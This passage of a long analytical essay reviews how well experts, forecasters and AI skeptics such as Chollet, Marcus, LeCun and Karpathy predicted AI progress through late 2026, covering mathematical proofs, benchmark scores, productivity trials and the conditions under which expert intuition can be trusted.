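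On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two days later, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the result. Hansen (2026) then argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If so, the computer's check is no evidence that the written proof is correct. The Lean code might still prove the theorem by a different argument, provided that it states the right theorem.

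The other claim is much more secure. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI system Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct a day later. Their check of the statement addresses the kind of worry Hansen raised. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's existing definition of the hypothesis, to make sure he hadn't proved something easier.

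The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president later said it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The article also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. These delays matter more for the prize than for scoring the forecasts, since several independent programs have checked the proof.

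The event in LEAP's question has almost certainly happened. The median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040, correctly judging it more likely than not, though few can have expected it so soon. The AI Impacts question is harder to settle. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, so it's debatable whether AI solved the problem. If Alpöge's proof counts, it was a surprise for a typical researcher, whose median answer of 2054 implies about a 5% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, assuming the same chance every year.

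One such event could be bad luck, but AI also solved other open problems in the same year. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, and describes a claim in July that Claude had found a counterexample to another long-standing conjecture. The researchers' median forecast was much too late for this kind of mathematics, even if some of the claims turn out to contain errors.

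### Forecasters who got the benchmarks about right

Not everyone underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 took part. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse them.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
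| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

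The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. For the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it 81% of the time on average, so the stated uncertainty was about right. For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, and these errors cancelled in the overall median.

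These forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Although 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, only about 15% of the whole group had more than five years of it. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, compared with 2042 in the AI Impacts survey taken at about the same time. The accurate benchmark forecasts may seem to show that people who expect HLMI early understand AI progress better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* leans towards that conclusion when it says that those forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030.

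The survey's own data count against that inference. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it earlier (slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance). People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about what the scores measure. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores can't show whether a system that does well on the benchmark is close to being able to run a hospital or a building site.

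### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The clearest overestimate concerns AI's usefulness at work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Both experts and the programmers themselves had predicted that AI would speed up the work, but according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been small.

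METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

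The later figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and these are presumably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put others off. METR considers its new data very weak evidence of the size of the change, but thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026. If so, the experts who predicted a speed-up in early 2025 were wrong about the tools of the time but might have been right a year later.

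Company leaders have also predicted advances that didn't arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had settled by September 2026. Only Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth came from a leading researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

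The one-in-five hit rate is limited evidence of researchers' accuracy because the site picks high-profile predictions, and the people who make them are not typical of researchers or even of company leaders. The site also grades Hinton on the number of radiologists, but the quoted claim was partly about whether AI would read scans better than they do, so he could have been roughly right about the technology even though he was badly wrong about the profession.

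Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He compares several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. He also cites an estimate that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show an especially fast route to AGI.

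Todd and the Ledger can both be right, because the Ledger gives the same grade to a forecast that comes true a year late and one that never comes true. The length of the delay matters to forecasters, since a one-year delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2035. Todd's comparison is informal, though, and he has a stake in it because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also publishes his own misses, including a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

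### When revisions keep going the same way

Forecasters can also look for bias without waiting for AGI, by checking whether researchers' dates keep moving in the same direction. The median HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. A forecaster may therefore have reason to expect the next median to be earlier too, and to adjust for that now.

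The argument rests on a rule of probability. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035. They think there is a 20% chance that next year's news will raise this to 40%, and an 80% chance that it will lower it to 15%. The average of the two possible later figures is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15%, which is 20%, the same as today. In general, where *e* stands for each piece of news that might arrive,

P(A | K) = Σ P(*e* | K) × P(A | K, *e*).

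If the average on the right came to 30%, the person would already have grounds for saying 30%. A consistent forecaster can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction on average. Someone whose revisions are predictably upwards is leaving out something they could have included from the start.

The rule applies to probabilities, and median dates behave a little differently. As years pass without AGI, the earliest possible dates are ruled out and the median tends to move later. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, the median would always be the same number of years away. Researchers who said 2061 in 2016 would then have said 2069 in 2024 if they had learned nothing new. They said 2042, 27 years earlier than that. Most people probably expect the yearly chance to rise, which makes this drift smaller, but the survey median still moved earlier when the passage of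 time alone would have moved it later.

That makes the series more striking, but it doesn't prove a bias. There have been only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The change between 2016 and 2022 was also tiny. The large move in 2023 came after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and the survey invited a wider group of people. Even a well-calibrated group can be badly surprised once. The five-year move in 2024 is harder to explain as part of the same surprise, unless researchers were still adjusting to it.

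LEAP's panelists revised their own forecasts, and changes in who answers can't explain those revisions. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. It asked again nine months later. The institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

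Researchers' dates had fallen by early 2025, but not every group's dates kept falling. The Metaculus crowd moved its AGI dates later in 2025 and 2026, while AI was beating many forecasts of benchmark scores. Some of this shift may be due to time passing, since a forecaster who assumes a steady yearly chance of AGI would move the date back by up to about a year each year. Metaculus was one of the best-calibrated groups in Steinhardt's contests, so its members are unlikely to have moved their dates later because they didn't know about the benchmark results.

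A bias may also disappear once people notice it. Todd traces his early misses to two mistakes. He set his forecasts about halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster one since 2024, and he didn't realize that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If researchers have done the same, a forecaster who moves the researchers' most recent dates earlier to make up for their old errors will correct the same mistake twice.

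### Why the record is weaker than it looks

The tournament, LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys are weaker evidence for discounting researchers' skepticism than they appear, because the surprises were not all independent. MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems all concern mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Developers can therefore train a system on huge numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. They can do the same with programming problems that have automatic tests. Researchers who underestimated this kind of training would have missed all of these questions for the same reason. Their forecasts for work that can't be checked quickly, such as managing people or running a long experiment, could be much more accurate, or could overestimate progress.

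The evidence about useful work is mixed. METR's first trial went against the optimists, and Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. But revenue has repeatedly beaten forecasts. The AI Digest respondents, a very optimistic group, expected only about half of the 2025 total. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Customers presumably pay because they find the systems useful, so forecasters underestimated more than test scores. Revenue doesn't show how close the systems are to doing every task, however.

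Almost all the misses also come from one unusually fast period. In early 2025, Todd says, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had allowed for a slowdown now looks too skeptical, though allowing for one may still have been reasonable given what was known at the time. Forecasters need results from other periods to tell whether the misses reflect a lasting bias or one run of fast years.

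The few evaluations of past AI forecasts reach different conclusions. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. It judged their forecasts "just right" overall, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT, which much of the press treated as a shock.

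The 2022 tournament will provide a longer test in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

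## What became of the skeptics' specific objections?

When a survey's median forecast turns out too late, it's hard to tell which of the respondents' beliefs about AI were wrong. Some well-known skeptics have said more specifically what they think current systems lack, and later results bear on several of their claims. The five cases here are famous, so they don't show how often skeptics in general are right, but they help show which kinds of doubt a forecaster can learn from.

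### Chollet on unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that large language models are a dead end for AGI. In his view, a language model stores a huge number of patterns from its training text and reapplies them, so it should fail at any task unlike those in the text, even an easy one. According to Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet also thought OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, because language models attracted money that other approaches could have used.

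Chollet had already published a test of this, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A high score from a language model would have counted against Chollet, but in mid-2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5%.

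Six months later ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The model scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test used secret ones. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 was a reasoning model, meaning that it wrote out many intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025 Chollet accepted that a system that passed the test had more than memorized skill, but added that passing showed "rather little" about how close the system was to human intelligence.

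ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, though at least two untrained members of the public had solved each one. The best AI scores reached 40% to 50% by December. In a Fast Company interview reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet attributed these scores to "preemptive brute forcing", in which companies try to guess every possible task in advance. Chollet (2025) still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

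ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 (ARC Prize, 2026), replacing the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in advance that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The table gives some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with Astra's second score added.

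| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% (62.7% with standard software) |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

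ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard software, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other software preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare companies. The list of results doesn't show which software produced each score, so the November figures may not be comparable with the 62.7%. This matters little for Chollet's objection, since the games are just as unfamiliar to a model whichever software it uses.

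Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public before the launch and expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. With the more helpful software, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Chollet said in September that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

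Chollet's original claim that language models were a "dead end" was wrong in the sense that matters to a forecaster, because investment in them led fairly directly to the systems that passed his tests. Companies made reasoning models by training language models further. His claim might still be literally correct if Astra doesn't count as a plain language model, and ARC Prize (2025) does consider reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs".

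Chollet's suspicion of high scores on ARC-AGI-2 has held up better. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on that benchmark but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can do well on the puzzles without being able to learn a new game. Success on ARC-AGI-3 could be narrow too, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

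### Marcus on scaling, mathematics and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has raised several objections, with mixed results. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Few people would have disputed this in February 2025, but it's hard to see what could refute it now, because nobody is relying on pure scaling. Companies have combined larger models with reasoning, tools and training on checkable problems. Todd counts four separate sources of progress and says all of them have kept working, so a forecaster learns little from being told that one would not have been enough alone.

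In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus claimed that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". This claim is more useful because it predicts a slowdown. In a keynote in October 2025 he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence, and R&D World notes that he had correctly predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. But the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Even if most of that gain came from new training methods rather than scale, anyone who expected AI progress to slow because of Marcus's claim would have been badly wrong.

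Marcus was also wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that AI has since made, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". An AI solution to a famous open problem would have counted against Marcus, and the Riemann proof with Claude is a strong candidate for such a solution. Todd says that AI had also solved hundreds of less famous but important problems by October 2026.

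OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the more debatable case. Hansen's criticism of the computer-checked version still needs an answer, but mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page written proof is technically correct. They also found it almost unreadable and said it had taught them little so far. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI's 10,000 agents took the same broad approach as two mathematicians who were already making progress. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. These are good reasons to think less of the achievement, but it still far exceeds what Marcus expected.

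In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) replied that the system behind OpenAI's October results could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software with "no generality whatsoever". He pointed out that OpenAI had not published its procedure or failure rate. This complaint is fair because a system that solves half the problems it attempts is very different from one that solves one in ten thousand.

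Marcus's oldest objection, that language models are unreliable, has not been settled. He said in the 2025 keynote that they "do stupid things all the time". A year later Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the newest Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet had great trouble working out what the user wanted. In its launch post for the first Astra, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that this figure changed to 2% for a while and then changed back. But no one can test the objection without first saying what error rate counts as unreliable, and a rate of 4% might be fine for first drafts but disastrous for prescriptions.

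### What a public bet reveals

Marcus has also bet on his views against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000.

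The odds are strong evidence of what Brundage believes but almost no evidence of what Marcus believes. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, the two sides break even when 2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is about 91%. Brundage should accept only if he thinks success is more likely than that. Marcus should accept if he thinks it is any less likely, even if he puts it at 85%. A later note to the bet tells readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

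A win for Brundage would also be stronger evidence about AI than a win for Marcus. Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But Marcus would win even if AI failed only at the prize-winning books, the Oscar-caliber screenplays and the Nobel-caliber science, which almost every human professional would fail at too. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so someone could expect Marcus to win without doubting AI's abilities much.

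*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction for 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. By his own count, his prediction was right by a wide margin, but he has a stake in the count and the judges have not ruled yet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though simple turn-based games are far from "almost any" new game.

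### LeCun's verdict and his arguments for it

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The claim has no date and doesn't specify how much a company can add to a language model before it becomes something else. Almost nothing short of AGI could count against the claim, and even AGI might not settle it, because if a reasoning model with tools and memory reached human level, LeCun could credit the additions.

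Some of his supporting arguments are much easier to test. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Text-trained models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, which counts against him. Later models may have read discussions of his example, so their answers to that exact question are weak evidence. But they can also answer many variations on it, which memorizing one podcast wouldn't explain.

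In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. LeCun concluded that long answers were bound to go wrong without a substantial redesign of the models.

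Long, correct answers would count against LeCun's argument. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is probably about 100,000 tokens long. To have an even chance of writing that much correctly in one attempt, a model would need an error rate below about 1 in 144,000 per token. More likely, the formula's assumption fails, because OpenAI's agents could notice mistakes, abandon failed attempts and start again. The argument may still be right about a model that never checks its work. LeCun could call the checking a redesign, but it arrived within a few years and kept the language model. His diagnosis might have been partly correct, but it gave no good reason to expect a long delay.

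### Karpathy on learning at work

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he noted that people now usually leave out physical work. He said AI still lacked several abilities, including using a computer well and continual learning. A new employee can remember Monday's correction on Friday and gradually get better at the job, but a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release, so it can use a correction only while it has access to the conversation or to a note about it.

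Karpathy's date of about 2035 is earlier than the 2042 median in the AI Impacts survey, though commentators often class him as a skeptic. Someone whose forecast was near that median would have had reason to move it earlier after hearing him. He described his timelines at the time as far longer than those common among AI enthusiasts in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with people who deny that AI is making progress.

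Karpathy's decade hasn't run out, but the abilities he said were missing can be checked sooner. Computer use improved quickly, with the best score on OSWorld's computer tasks almost tripling during 2025. Learning on the job is harder to judge. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that much of its trouble was in retaining what it had worked out, and that engineers can help with this without changing the model. But the games are short, so they don't test learning over months. Stronger evidence against Karpathy would be a system that spends six months in one job and gets much better at it without the developer retraining it.

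Nobody yet has a good measure of the gap between AI's performance on clean tests and on messy real-world work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. It describes the best attempts to study messy work as rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. Karpathy's working habits fit his doubt. He coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for letting AI write software without looking at the code, but TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* reports that he has since moved on to "agentic engineering", which involves much more checking.

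### Slow effects on the economy

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy only "on the timescale of decades". They reason that after researchers invent a method, companies have to build products from it, other organisations have to adopt the products, and people have to reorganise their work to get most of the benefit. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. A better model speeds up only the first steps. Large changes in output or employment within a few years would count against the argument.

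Todd accepts that those changes haven't appeared, and reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, according to R&D World, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that new models could do about 80% of a user's tasks, up from about 20%. The two figures measure different things, and Brockman has a product to sell. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a wide gap between what AI can do and what most people use it for.

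It is weak support, though, because Todd and most other forecasters also expected little economic effect by now.

Other figures suggest faster adoption. Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with only 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic's yearly revenue rate was about $65 billion, while even the fast scenario in *AI 2027* had put the largest AI company at only $38 billion by then. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined rate of $100 billion in July was still only about 0.3% of the American economy, but it was more than three times the combined rate of those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025. If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would equal a tenth of the American economy in under two years. That is very unlikely, but it shows why forecasters should watch how fast adoption is growing as well as its present level.

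In METR's first programming trial, experienced programmers were slower with AI, which helps to explain why adoption can lag. If programmers, who have some of the best AI tools, need time to benefit from them, hospitals and law firms may need longer. This supports a late date for broad economic change, but it is weak evidence about when a capable system will exist.

### Which objections still stand

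| Objection | What would count against it | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet: language models can't handle unfamiliar tasks | High scores on secret, unfamiliar tasks | Overtaken |
| Marcus: forecasts of rapid progress in mathematics are fantasy | AI solutions to famous open problems | Overtaken |
| LeCun: errors build up as answers get longer | Long, correct answers | Overtaken for systems that check their work |
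| Marcus: AI is unreliable | An agreed error rate on ordinary work | Standing, but has no threshold |
| Karpathy: AI can't learn on the job | Months of improvement in one job without retraining | Standing |
| Karpathy: AGI is about a decade away | AGI well before 2035 | Standing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: economic effects will take decades | Large changes in output or employment within years | Standing, with little testing so far |
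| Marcus: pure scaling won't produce AGI | Unclear, since nobody relies on it | Too vague to test |
| LeCun: language models are not a viable path | Unclear, even if AGI arrives | Too vague to test |

All three overtaken objections concerned things that a computer or an expert can check. Those that still stand concern long periods of work or the whole economy, where evidence comes slowly. They may have survived because they are right or because nobody has had time to refute them, so their survival alone is weak evidence for them.

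### Moving to a new objection

Critics often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, a member of the forum that reposted Chollet's interview predicted that language models would do well on it, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. Language models did do well, and ARC Prize is planning new benchmarks. But ARC Prize also called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, and Chollet changed his forecast.

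Adding new objections as old ones are met can keep a forecast from responding to progress. Suppose a skeptic thinks AGI by 2035 needs three advances, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving in time. The chance of AGI by then is 12.5%. If one advance arrives, the chance should double to 25%. If the skeptic then adds a fourth requirement, also with a 50% chance, the forecast returns to 12.5%, as if the advance had not happened. The addition could still be reasonable if the success revealed something new, such as that a test was easier than it looked. But someone who adds a requirement every time should have expected this, started with a lower probability, and raised it as the advances came.

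Chollet's objections mostly hold up. In 2024 he was already stressing that children could do the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so his later description of them as a minimal test wasn't an excuse invented after o3. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize's stated purpose is to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it needs a new test whenever AI passes the old one. Chollet's remark about brute forcing is less impressive because he made it after scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen, though Inkling's results later gave it some support.

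Marcus's record is more mixed. On 3 September 2026, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he suggested that Astra would do best in areas where answers can be checked. He also says he has been writing since 1998 about systems failing outside their training. His caution about the mathematics was therefore not new. But a year earlier he had called that kind of progress fantasy, and if AI does best where answers can be checked, mathematics should have been one of the likelier places for a breakthrough.

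Marcus also found Astra "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and Astra had kept track of the games in a compact, code-like notation. ARC Prize did observe this notation, but believers in scaling could also claim the result if a largely learned system developed it through training. Marcus says outsiders don't know much about how Astra works, so we can't yet tell from its notes which side was right.

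Chollet's objection has been the most useful of the five to forecasters, even though it failed. In March 2026 they had his explanation of what AI lacked, a test on which AI scored below 1%, and his statement that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress. They could decide in advance how much to raise their forecasts if scores rose that way, and by September they had a result that Chollet himself accepted. Someone who lowered a forecast because of LeCun's general verdict would have had no similar occasion to reconsider. Karpathy's doubt about AI learning on the job could become as useful if someone builds a good test of it, and forecasters can already write down what result would convince them.

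## Does building AI make someone good at predicting it?

Chollet and LeCun understand language models far better than most forecasters do, yet both underestimated what companies would build from them. Knowing how a technology works is only part of predicting it. An engineer who designs jet engines knows how they burn fuel, but the year in which airlines switch to hydrogen also depends on fuel prices, regulation and future inventions. The date of AGI depends not only on how today's models work but also on investment, the supply of chips and future discoveries, about which an AI researcher may know no more than anyone else.

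### Two conditions for trusting expert intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person needs a good opportunity to learn those clues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

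Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect that information.

Someone can meet the conditions for expertise in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. People often don't notice when they have moved outside their expertise. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost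 worthless, but he still felt sure. A researcher's confidence in a date for AGI is therefore poor evidence that the date is right.

AI researchers make several kinds of prediction, and they get more practice and quicker feedback on some than on others. Those who train models can often learn within days or weeks whether a change has helped, and they may repeat this hundreds of times, so their hunches about the next experiment deserve some trust.

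Next year's benchmark scores are harder to predict. There are useful clues while companies keep using the same methods, but a new method can make those clues misleading, as when o3 raised the best FrontierMath score more than tenfold in one announcement. Feedback takes a year, and mainly people who wrote down their forecasts learn from it.

AGI has never arrived, so nobody has been able to practise predicting its arrival and get feedback. The arguments over Astra suggest that people won't agree on when it has arrived. The environment may be somewhat more regular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that models have improved fairly predictably with scale. But nobody knows which point on those trends corresponds to AGI.

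These conditions apply to intuitions, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. If a researcher predicts 2040 by extrapolating spending on chips and stating what level would be enough, a forecaster can check the calculation without trusting the researcher's instincts. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey don't have to do such a calculation, so many of their dates are probably intuitions.

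### What Tetlock's study of experts found

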